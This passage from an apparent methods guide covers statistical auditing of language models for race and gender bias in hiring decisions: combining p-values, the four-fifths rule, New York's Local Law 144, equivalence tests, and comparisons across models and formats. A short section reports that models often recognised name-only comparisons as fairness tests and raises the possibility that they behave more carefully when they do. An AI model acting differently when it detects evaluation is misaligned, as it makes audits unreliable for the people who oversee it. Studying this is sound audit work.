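*Accurate p-Value Calculation for Generalized Fisher's Combination Tests Under Dependence* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) gives the distribution of T. If the null hypothesis is true in every role and the p-values are independent and continuous, T follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. Each role contributes 2 on average, so T should be around 82 for 41 roles. Small p-values make T larger.

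The method tests the hypothesis that there is no difference in any role. If the test rejects it, at least one role has a difference, but the result doesn't show how many roles differ, which ones, or by how much. Suppose six roles have p-values of 0.5 and a seventh has 0.0002. Then T is 25.4 with 14 degrees of freedom, which gives a combined p-value of 0.03. Seven roles with p-values of 0.15 give a similar combined p-value, 0.02, although none is significant individually.

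The combined test can also disagree with the pooled gap. Over all roles, GPT-3.5's acceptance rate for White men is 0.98 points below average. If emails are independent, this gap has a p-value of 0.17, but An and colleagues mark the result as significant at the 1% level. With eight roles, that requires a T of at least 32.0. The secretary role, with a p-value of 0.02, contributes 7.8, so the other seven must contribute about 24, rather than the 14 expected by chance. White men's average shortfall in those seven roles is only about 0.45 points. Most likely, they do clearly worse than average in some roles and better in others, although the table describes them only as "significantly below average". A reporting error is also possible.

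### Where Fisher's method can go wrong

Adding one to both counts in the permutation test rules out p-values of zero, which would make T infinite. But the smallest possible p-value from 5,000 shuffles is then 0.0002, so a single role can add at most about 17 to T. If the other 40 roles add their expected total of 80, T is 97 and the combined p-value is about 0.12. Fisher's method can therefore miss strong discrimination in one role among many. A Bonferroni correction for 41 roles would give that role a p-value of 0.008.

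Combining one-sided p-values across roles can also support opposite conclusions. Suppose an auditor tests whether a model favors women and gets p-values of 0.001 for secretaries and 0.999 for carpenters. Fisher's method combines them into 0.008. Testing whether the model favors men gives 0.999 and 0.001, which also combine into 0.008. The auditor could report that the model significantly favors women or that it significantly favors men. Two-sided p-values avoid this contradiction, but the combined result then doesn't show which gender the model favors.

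The most serious problem in the running example is that the tests are not independent, because every role uses the same 300 names. *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that ignoring dependence can produce far too many false positives. Suppose the chance variation in a group's gaps has a correlation of 0.3 between any two of the 41 roles. This would happen if the names' true acceptance rates had a standard deviation of about 4 points and each name's advantage were the same in every role. Fisher's method at the 5% level would then give false positives about 15% of the time, even if each role's two-sided p-value were valid on its own.

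A common correction, Brown's method, adjusts the distribution of T to have the right mean and variance. Zhang and Wu show that it still produces too many false positives at strict significance levels, particularly with two-sided p-values.

### Other ways to combine roles

Stouffer's method converts each one-sided p-value to a z-score, adds the z-scores and divides by √n. Gaps in opposite directions cancel, so it tests for a consistent preference rather than for any difference. It is also very sensitive to dependence between roles. With 41 roles and a correlation of 0.3, a two-sided test at the 5% level would give false positives 59% of the time. An auditor who knows the correlations can correct for this by dividing by the sum's actual standard deviation instead of √n. Yu and colleagues found that Stouffer's method, once adjusted for dependence, had the most power for combining normally distributed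 test statistics.

The Cauchy combination method averages tan((0.5 − pᵢ) × π) over the roles and converts the average, A, to a p-value:

p = 0.5 − arctan(A)/π.

Very small p-values dominate the average, so the method is good at detecting a large gap in a single role. It is also much less sensitive to dependence. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared two broad classes of methods in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, and found that only the Cauchy and Simes methods use the same significance threshold for independent p-values as for identical ones. But the Cauchy method is not valid under every kind of dependence, and Yu and colleagues constructed a case in which it gave too many false positives. It also fails if any p-value is exactly 1, because the average becomes minus infinity. A permutation test can give a p-value of 1 when two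 groups have the same acceptance rate.

The table compares the methods on the two examples above, assuming independent roles and, for Stouffer's method, one-sided p-values.

| Method | Six roles at 0.5, one at 0.0002 | Seven roles at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Stouffer | 0.09 | 0.003 |
| Cauchy | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Bonferroni | 0.001 | 1 |

An auditor who tried all four methods and reported only the smallest p-value would find a significant result in both cases, so auditors need to choose the method in advance.

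Some methods, such as Bonferroni, are valid however the p-values depend on each other, but they can lose a lot of power. Chen and colleagues describe another such method, a version of Fisher's method that multiplies the geometric mean of the p-values by e, or about 2.72. In the example with one very small p-value, this raises the combined p-value from 0.03 to 0.44.

An auditor who has the name-level results can avoid this loss by shuffling the names once for all roles, as in the Westfall-Young method, which preserves the dependence between roles. The auditor combines the group's standardized gaps in all roles into one number, recalculates it after each shuffle, and gets the p-value as in any permutation test. Yu and colleagues use the same principle in a bootstrap, recalculating all the tests on each resampled dataset. The combined number can be the sum of the standardized gaps to test for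 a consistent preference, the sum of their squares to test for gaps in any direction, or the largest absolute value to test for a single extreme role.

### Estimating how much the gaps vary

A combined p-value shows whether any role has a gap, but not how much the gaps vary between roles. A random-effects model estimates this variation directly. It treats each role's observed gap as

observed gap = average gap + the role's own deviation + chance error,

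and estimates the standard deviation of the roles' own deviations. If it is close to zero, the average describes every role well.

Kline and colleagues did this for the 108 companies in their experiment. They had sent each company up to 1,000 applications. Like Lum and colleagues, they corrected the variance for chance error by subtracting the average squared standard error. They estimated each standard error from the variation between jobs at the same company. The table shows their results for race and gender.

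| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap (points) | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Corrected standard deviation between companies (points) | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| p-value for "all companies have the same gap" | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| p-value for "no company favors the first group" | below 0.01 (White applicants) | 0.05 (men) |
| p-value for "no company favors the second group" | 1.00 (Black applicants) | below 0.01 (women) |

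On average, employers contacted men and women equally often, but individual companies did not. The true gender gaps had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies. If they follow a normal distribution, companies favored either men or women by 2.2 points on average, which is about the size of the average racial gap.

The last two rows show the results of tests for whether gaps run in opposite directions at different companies. A simple version takes the most extreme gap in one direction, measured in standard errors, and compares it with the most extreme value that chance would produce among 108 companies. Kline and colleagues used a more powerful version. They found evidence that some companies favored men and others favored women, but no evidence that any company favored Black applicants. A normal distribution with a mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 1.9 would put about one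 company in seven below zero, meaning that it favored Black applicants, so the normal model probably has the wrong shape for race.

To check that the differences were stable, Kline and colleagues compared each company's gaps in separate waves of applications. Chance errors in different waves are independent, so a covariance between waves can only come from lasting differences between companies. For gender, this gave a standard deviation of 2.9 points, close to the original estimate. But it takes much more data to identify which companies are responsible than to show that gaps vary. When Kline and colleagues limited the false discovery rate to 5%, they could identify only one company that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women.

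They also grouped the jobs by title. The corrected standard deviation between titles was 1.4 points for race and 1.1 for gender, but neither was significant after they accounted for which company posted each job. Job titles seemed to matter mainly because different companies hire for different jobs. An auditor of a language model can avoid confusing the effects of job and company by putting every role into the same prompts.

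The correction has to change when a model audit uses the same names in every role. If a group's names happen to raise its acceptance rate by the same amount in every role, this error shifts the average gap but not the differences between roles, so subtracting the full squared standard error would remove too much. A better approach is to adapt the comparison between waves by splitting the names in half, calculating every role's gap from each half, and using the covariance between the two sets of gaps as the variance between roles. This works only if the two halves use separately generated emails.

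### What to report beside the average

An audit that covers many roles should report the average gap together with the weights and the corrected standard deviation between roles. A model with an average gender gap of 0 points and a standard deviation of 3 points between roles behaves very differently from one whose gap is close to 0 in every role.

It also helps to report whether the gaps have a consistent direction. Keita and colleagues do this for salary estimates. Under their main instruction, the male version of a résumé got a higher average estimate for all six racial and ethnic groups in each of the ten combinations of model and recruiter persona. These 60 comparisons share the same résumés, so they aren't independent, but they show that the average doesn't hide a reversed gap in any of these groups.

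A count of the roles that favor each group is less informative without the size of the gaps. Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, asked models to choose one of eight names for each of 40 occupations. White women were GPT-3.5's most frequent choice in 28 occupations and Black women in none, but the count doesn't show how far ahead White women were in those 28.

Finally, the auditor should publish every role's gap with its uncertainty, as *A Discrimination Report Card* does for companies. If readers are likely to pick out the extreme roles, the auditor can also print estimates that move each gap toward the average in proportion to its noise. With a variance of v between roles and a standard error of s, the adjusted gap is

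average gap + v/(v + s²) × (observed gap − average gap).

In GPT-3.5's decisions about secretaries, women's observed lead is 3.58 points, with a standard error of 1.79. Their average lead across roles is 2.29 points. If the true standard deviation between roles were 1 point, the adjusted lead for secretaries would be 2.60 points, much closer to the average than to the observed lead.

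## How large a gap has to be to matter

With enough data, almost any gap is statistically significant. An and colleagues' largest runs have 126,000 emails per group. If the emails are independent and the model accepts about half of them, a gap of 0.39 percentage points between two groups gives a p-value below 0.05. With a million emails per group, 0.14 points would be enough.

In a recent audit, Gao and colleagues compared 48,048 pairs of applications that differed in gender. Gemma-4-31B accepted women 0.18 percentage points more often than men (p = 0.023), or about one extra acceptance for every 550 applications.

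Practical significance means a gap is large enough to matter to the people affected. It depends on what the decision is and how many people it reaches, so no statistical test can measure it. A gap of 0.18 percentage points means 18 fewer acceptances for a group per 10,000 applications, while GPT-3.5's gap of 3.78 points between Hispanic women and Hispanic men means 378 fewer for the men. Even the smaller gap would affect 18,000 people if a tool handled ten million applications, though no single applicant would notice it.

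An and colleagues call their gaps "small but statistically significant", but they still find a 3.78-point disadvantage worrying when it depends only on a name.

### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

Whether a gap looks large also depends on how the auditor expresses it. An auditor can report the difference between two acceptance rates, their ratio, or the odds ratio, which divides one group's odds (acceptances divided by rejections) by the other's. The table compares the groups with the lowest and highest acceptance rates among the six in Llama2-13b's decisions, broken down by the qualifications stated in the prompt.

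| Qualifications | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Difference (points) | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not qualified | 2.51% (Hispanic women) | 3.19% (White men) | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Somewhat qualified | 31.28% (Hispanic men) | 37.21% (White women) | 5.93 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Not stated | 29.22% (Hispanic men) | 34.81% (Black women) | 5.59 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Highly qualified | 58.40% (Hispanic men) | 62.72% (White women) | 4.32 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

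The gap among "not qualified" applicants is the largest of any qualification level when measured as a ratio, but the smallest when measured as a difference. Out of 1,000 applicants in the group with the lowest acceptance rate, about 7 lose an acceptance because of the gap if they are not qualified, and about 43 if they are highly qualified. The difference therefore better shows how many people a gap affects, while the ratio shows how much it changes a person's chances.

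As with Mistral-7b, the ratio depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. Among highly qualified applicants, Hispanic men get 7% fewer acceptances than White women but 12% more rejections.

The odds ratio avoids this problem, since switching from acceptances to rejections only inverts it. But readers easily mistake it for a ratio of rates. The two are almost the same when acceptances are rare, and differ more as acceptances become common. Someone who read the odds ratio of 0.83 for highly qualified applicants as "17% fewer acceptances" would think the reduction was more than twice its real size. If an auditor publishes both groups' acceptance rates, readers can calculate all three measures.

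### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for a ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. It uses the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group.

The agencies generally regard a ratio below four fifths (0.80) for a race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure puts the group at a substantial disadvantage.

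All eight columns of An and colleagues' main table would pass the four-fifths rule. Their lowest impact ratios over 41 roles range from 0.87 for GPT-3.5 to 0.96 for Mistral-7b. The employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study would fail, with a ratio of 0.67. In the table above, only the decisions about unqualified applicants fail, although they have by far the smallest difference. The rule allows larger differences as acceptance rates rise. A group can be up to 2 percentage points behind when the highest acceptance rate is 10%, and up to 12 points behind when it is 60%.

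The ratio alone also doesn't show whether a gap could be due to chance. Suppose an unbiased model accepts 30% of applicants and an auditor collects 100 decisions for each of six groups. The lowest observed rate will be less than four fifths of the highest about nine times in ten. With 3,200 decisions per group, this would practically never happen. GPT-3.5's decisions about secretaries have an impact ratio of 0.72, but there are only 400 emails per group. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is just short of statistically significant after correcting for the selection of those two groups from six.

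Under the Guidelines, a difference that passes the four-fifths rule can still be adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A difference that fails the rule may not be adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. An auditor who reports only whether the ratio is above 0.80 therefore omits information needed to apply the Guidelines.

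A common objection to using 0.80 as a pass mark is that the rule is a screening device and not a definition of discrimination. The agencies said so themselves in explanatory questions and answers in 1979, where they called it a rule of thumb for directing their attention to serious discrepancies. A low ratio only starts the inquiry. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law against employment discrimination, a case then has three steps:

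1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, meaning that it falls more heavily on one group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The objection is even stronger for a name-based audit. The four-fifths rule was written for procedures such as written tests, which apply the same standard to applicants who may differ in skill. In a name-based audit, the applications differ only in the name, so the 20% allowance has no difference in skill to cover. A model that accepts Hispanic men at 87% of the rate for Hispanic women satisfies the rule, but the name still affects its decisions.

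### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated tools that employers use for hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have done the audit within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary.

The city's rules use the same impact ratio as the four-fifths rule. The published results include the auditor's ratios for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample.

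The scoring rate can understate a gap among the best-scoring applicants. If two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart, about 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top 5%, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.66.

The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report its size and its selection or scoring rate. The 2% limit is a poor guide to how precisely a category's rate is estimated. With 50,000 applicants, the auditor could exclude a category of 900 people, whose acceptance rate would have a standard error of only about 1.5 points. With 500 applicants, the auditor would have to include a category of ten people, whose acceptance rate would have a standard error of about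 14 points. If such a small category has the highest rate by chance, every other category's impact ratio falls. Like the maximum difference, the lowest impact ratio exaggerates the true gap on average.

Local Law 144 and its rules don't set a minimum ratio or require a significance test. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and still comply, although the result could invite a lawsuit under other laws. The audits normally use data on real applicants, and test data is allowed only if there are too few applicants. The ratios therefore reflect differences between the applicants as well as the tool's treatment of each group. A name-based audit removes those differences between applicants.

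### Federal policy in late 2026

The federal government has been moving away from disparate-impact liability since 2025, and the four-fifths rule is likely to lose its official status. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's likely intent, and so pressure employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, a disparate impact should lead to liability only if it strongly suggests intentional discrimination. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former leaders of the enforcement agencies objected that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence no other justice joined.

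OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. HR Daily Advisor reported that the Labor Department had repealed its rules for federal contractors, which included the Guidelines, effective October 26. The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind its own version in January 2027. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review.

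If the Guidelines were rescinded, Title VII's disparate-impact provisions would remain in force, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce them, as the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out. Employers would lose an official method for showing that a selection procedure is valid. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, defends the provisions in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring. The Supreme Court has agreed to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a dispute over school admissions, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the case could also affect employment law.

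Local Law 144 is a city law, so the federal rescissions do not repeal it. Gao and colleagues still listed it as a requirement in June 2026. They also report that a federal judge in California that month allowed class-action claims against the software company Workday to proceed. The claims allege that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

The federal changes probably matter less for name-based audits than for statistics on real applicants. In its opinion, the Justice Department targets liability for unequal effects without intent, but accepts that Title VII forbids treating people differently because of their race or sex. A name-based audit tests for something much closer to that kind of different treatment. Whether a court would attribute a model's reaction to a name to the employer is a separate legal question that can't be settled by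 measuring acceptance rates.

### Do small gaps accumulate?

An and colleagues argue that small gaps deserve attention because they can accumulate when an applicant has to pass several slightly discriminatory stages. If every stage has the same impact ratio r, the ratio after k stages is r^k. The table applies GPT-3.5's acceptance rates for Hispanic women and Hispanic men at each of three stages.

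| Stages passed | Hispanic women | Hispanic men | Difference (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.23% | 24.45% | 3.78 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 7.97% | 5.98% | 1.99 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 0.79 | 0.65 |

Each stage passes the four-fifths rule on its own, but two stages together fail it. The difference in percentage points shrinks because few applicants from either group are left. The difference can instead grow when most applicants pass each stage. If 90% of one group and 87% of the other pass each stage, the difference rises from 3 points after one stage to 9.2 after five, and the impact ratio falls from 0.97 to 0.84.

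This calculation assumes that the impact ratio is the same at every stage, but the first stage changes the mix of applicants who reach the second. Suppose half the applicants in each group are strong and half are weak. A model accepts every strong applicant, but only 50% of the weak ones in group A and 25% in group B. The pass rates are 75% and 62.5%, an impact ratio of 0.83. If a second stage applies the same rule, multiplying the ratios predicts an overall ratio of 0.69. The actual ratio is 0.85, because most of the remaining applicants in both groups are strong and the model treats strong applicants equally. If the second stage instead accepts all the strong applicants and none of the weak ones, the overall gap disappears.

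Gaps also don't accumulate if the stages repeat the same decision. If a model always gives the same answer to the same application, running it again on the applications it accepted leaves the ratio unchanged. The total gap can also shrink or stop growing if a later stage favors the group that did worse earlier, or if the reviewer can't see names.

An and colleagues tested a single decision, so their data can't show which of these cases applies. To measure how a gap accumulates, an auditor would have to send the same applicants through the whole process and compare how many of each group reach the end.

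### Showing that a gap is small

An employer can't use a non-significant result alone to show that a model has no gap worth worrying about, because a small audit can miss a large gap. An audit's minimum detectable effect is the true gap that the audit would find significant 80% of the time. At the 5% significance level, this is about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for reaching significance and 0.84 for the 80% chance of doing so.

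For two groups with n independent decisions each and an acceptance rate of p, the minimum detectable effect is

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

This comes to 3.1 points for any two groups in GPT-3.5's column, and 8.7 points for the role of secretary. An auditor needs about 33,000 decisions per group to detect a gap of 1 point at an acceptance rate of 30%, and can calculate this before collecting data, given a rough guess at the acceptance rate.

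An equivalence test can show that a gap is small. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable gap, and then runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction, of the hypothesis that the true gap is at least that large. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The table shows four invented results with a margin of 2 points.

| Estimated gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero (5% level) | Shown to be under 2 points |
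|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.7 to 1.7 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 to 3.0 | No | No |
| 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 to 4.2 | Yes | No |

The first audit finds a statistically significant gap that is within the margin. The second and third find no significant gap, but only the second shows that any gap is small.

### A penalty excluded for hiring but not for loans or medical care

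Vohra and Ravikiran used an equivalence test to check whether models rank applicants with Black names lower than those with White names when ranking four applications at a time. They took their margin from an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, in which the largest ranking penalty was 0.067 positions, for Asian names. A penalty of that size amounts to dropping one place in about one of every 15 rankings.

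The original hiring sample had 150 sets of four applications, and five models ranked each set. This sample was too small to show that the gap was within the margin, with a standard error of 0.090 positions and a p-value of 0.325 in the equivalence test. With 600 more sets, the combined estimate was 0.008 positions in favor of Black names, with a 90% interval from about −0.036 to +0.052. Both ends of the interval are within the margin, and the equivalence test's p-value is 0.013.

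Vohra and Ravikiran's interval for the gap runs from −0.036 to 0.052 positions. Negative values are penalties in the benchmark's results, so the upper limit on a penalty is 0.036 positions. They give it as 0.052, which is the limit on a gap in either direction, so the evidence against a penalty is somewhat stronger than their figure suggests.

The researchers disclose that they decided to collect more data after seeing the first result. Deciding this way can bias a test, but analyzing only the new sets avoids the problem because their results could not have influenced the decision. The estimate from the new sets is +0.005, with a 90% interval from about −0.045 to +0.055, which is also within the margin.

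The rankings for loans and medical triage remained unresolved because Vohra and Ravikiran did not extend those samples. The standard errors were 0.047 positions for loans and 0.083 for triage, so the minimum detectable effects were 0.132 and 0.232, both well above the margin. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side, which is 0.077 positions for loans and 0.137 for triage. Both distances exceed the margin, so even an estimate of zero would have failed the equivalence test. For an 80% chance of passing if the true gap is zero, the standard error would have to be about 0.023, which would take roughly four times as much data for loans and 13 times as much for triage.

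When the same models rated job applications one at a time from 1 to 5, applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White names. The 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.092, so the gap is significant before correction for multiple tests. It also passes an equivalence test against a margin of 0.090, with an upper limit of 0.084 and a p-value of 0.029. The result barely fits the first row of the table.

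To check that their analysis could detect a gap, the researchers also added disparities of known size to the triage rankings. The analysis estimated 0.48 positions for an added disparity of 0.50, and 0.19 for one of 0.25. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, but both confidence intervals included zero. The analysis can detect large gaps in the triage rankings but can't reliably detect one of 0.067 positions. The test also can't show whether the models noticed the names, because the disparities were added to the rankings.

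The margin needs a justification. Vohra and Ravikiran set theirs to the size of an effect that someone else published, so passing the test shows that the hiring gap is smaller than that effect, but does not show that the gap is harmless. An employer could instead start from the number of people affected. If a company screens 20,000 applicants from a group each year and considers 100 wrongful rejections too many, the margin is 0.5 percentage points. At an acceptance rate of 30%, an audit with two groups would need about 144,000 independent decisions per group for an 80% chance of showing that a model with no gap is within that margin.

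## How far the result depends on names, prompts and models

Every test described so far covers a single setup, with one set of names, one prompt and one version of a model. A gap that passes all of these tests can still disappear or reverse in the next audit of the same model.

### Four audits of GPT-3.5

Results for GPT-3.5 show how large this problem can be. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. The table compares its result with those of the running example and the audits by Gao and colleagues and Keita and colleagues.

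| Audit | Task | Gender gap | Gap between White and Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | Write an email with the outcome, no résumé | Women ahead by 2.29 percentage points | White names ahead by 0.40 points |
| An, Huang and colleagues | Score a résumé from 0 to 100 | Women ahead by 0.45 on the scale | White names ahead by 0.07 |
| Gao and colleagues | Answer yes or no to a résumé and job posting | Men ahead by 1.92 percentage points | White names ahead by 2.12 points |
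| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary as a regular recruiter | Men ahead by $1,130, or 1.4% | Varies with gender |

Chance can't explain the reversal of the gender gap. The gaps in the first and third audits differ by 4.2 percentage points, more than six standard errors if decisions are independent. But the audits used different names, jobs and temperatures, only one included a résumé, and they may have used different versions of GPT-3.5. The model accepted 26% of applicants in one audit and 91% in the other. With so many differences, we can't tell which one reversed the gap.

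Audits of the same model version can also disagree. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of GPT-3.5 version 0613, one that found extensive gender and racial bias and one that found neither.

### Are Black men at a disadvantage?

An, Huang and colleagues randomized the experience, education and skills on résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, and gave each résumé a name typical of Black or White women or men. GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 higher than White men, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. The race gap averaged over women and men is 0.07, which is not significant at the 5% level, because Black women's high scores nearly cancel Black men's low ones.

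Small differences in scores matter if an employer uses a cutoff. With a cutoff of 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with White men, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass, White women 1.4 points more likely, and Black women 1.7 points more likely.

The 2025 journal version covers five models. The researchers report in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) that all five favored women and most scored Black men below White men. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, found a more extreme pattern in three embedding models, which convert text to numbers so that software can match résumés to job descriptions. The models selected résumés with White men's names significantly more often than those with Black men's names in all 27 combinations of model and occupation.

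Other audits don't find this disadvantage. In the running example, GPT-3.5 accepted Black men slightly more often than White men (25.29% against 25.11%). In *AgentFairBench*, which tested four models, White men's names had the lowest scores in all four hiring comparisons that remained significant after correction. Gao and colleagues tested every combination of gender and race but reported gaps only for gender and race separately, which could hide a low rate for Black men. The disadvantage is therefore well supported for particular models and tasks, but it isn't a general property of language models.

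### Change across model generations

Gao and colleagues gave all their models the same prompt and applications, which makes the models easier to compare. In the table of their results, positive gaps favor White names or men, and "n.s." marks gaps whose 95% confidence interval includes zero. The acceptance rates come from the race comparison.

| Model | Released | Acceptance rate (%) | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
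|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 91 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25 | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40 | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
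| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58 | −0.40 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78 | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favor Black names, though the results for Gemini and Grok are no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction for fourteen models. Ten of the twelve later models with gender results favor women.

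The audit is good evidence about these fourteen models, but weaker evidence of a change between generations, because it includes only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5. The running example covers four others from that year. Mistral-7b, Llama2-7b and Llama2-70b accepted Black names 0.5 to 1.0 points more often than White names, and only Llama2-13b favored White names, so GPT-3.5 may not be typical of its generation.

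Gao and colleagues also report that models favoring White names tend to favor men, and suggest that later training to make models behave well changed both preferences together. The correlation is about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both results but about −0.1 without GPT-3.5, so the pattern depends on that one model.

The gaps are also hard to compare because acceptance rates range from 13% to 91%. Llama-3.1-8B has a larger race gap than GPT-3.5 in percentage points, but a smaller one when measured by odds ratio (1.13, compared with about 1.3 for GPT-3.5).

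### Ratings, decisions and rankings

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the question's format changes the result. In the charitable-aid benchmark that supplied their equivalence margin, models had favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. If this reversal were common, differences in format could explain many conflicts between audits.

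The experiment covered hiring, loans and medical triage, each with twelve profiles and three formats: ratings from 1 to 5, yes-or-no decisions and rankings of four applications. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. The experiment took 40,726 requests, including follow-up tests.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and of women with men, in each domain and format. None remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The loan ratings came close to significance, with Black names rated 0.045 points higher than White names, about three standard errors from zero. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.2.

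The experiment didn't reproduce the reversal between ratings and rankings, but it can't fully exclude one. For Black applicants in hiring, the difference between the two formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17, which is wide enough to include a reversal as large as the one in the aid benchmark. The equivalence tests described earlier excluded a ranking penalty of the published size only for hiring.

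The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their names. The first candidate in a list ranked 0.11 positions (0.094 standard deviations) higher than otherwise expected. The largest of the twelve demographic effects on rankings was smaller, at 0.049 standard deviations, but not significantly so. An auditor who always listed the White name first could mistake this advantage for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by rotating the names through all four positions.

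### When the model recognizes the audit

A model that recognizes a fairness test might behave more carefully than it would in normal use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models the earlier requests and asked what each was for. When the four applications in a set differed only in names that signaled different races, the models described 89% of the requests as tests of fairness or bias. When the applications also differed in quality, the share fell to 2%.

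How the question was asked strongly affected these figures. When a multiple-choice question offered a fairness test as one answer, the models chose it for 70% of the sets with mixed quality, but also for 74% of similar sets in which all the names came from the same group and there was no demographic difference to detect. The multiple-choice question therefore greatly overstates how often the models recognize a fairness test.

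The models ranked all four applicants equally whenever the applications were identical except for the racial signal. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties don't suggest a hidden racial preference. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is the sensible answer for equally qualified applicants. This kind of comparison can't show whether a model has a preference that would affect a close decision.

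A model is probably less likely to recognize a fairness test when it sees only one application at a time, as in the running example and Gao and colleagues' audit. When asked in an open-ended way, the models described none of Vohra and Ravikiran's single-application requests as fairness tests.

### What a name conveys

Names can suggest social class as well as race and gender. *AgentFairBench* found that the social class that models inferred for a person varied with the race suggested by the name. Part of a gap between White and Black names could therefore be a response to class.

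A model that associates a name with a class doesn't necessarily use that association in its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with 30 Chilean surnames: ten associated with the elite, ten common and ten rare. The models first guessed each person's educational background by dividing 100 probability points among possible answers. Seven of the eight gave elite surnames significantly more points for high-status schooling than they gave common ones, with average differences of 7 to 62 points.

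The same models then judged applications that were identical except for the surname. In five of the eight models, the difference between elite and common surnames was shown to be smaller than 0.10 standard deviations, and no model clearly favored elite surnames by more than that. The correlation between how strongly a model associated surnames with class and how much the surnames affected its decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63). With only eight models, a correlation had to be above about 0.7 to be significant, so there could still be a moderate relationship. Still, an auditor can't attribute a gap to class just because the model associates the names with different classes.

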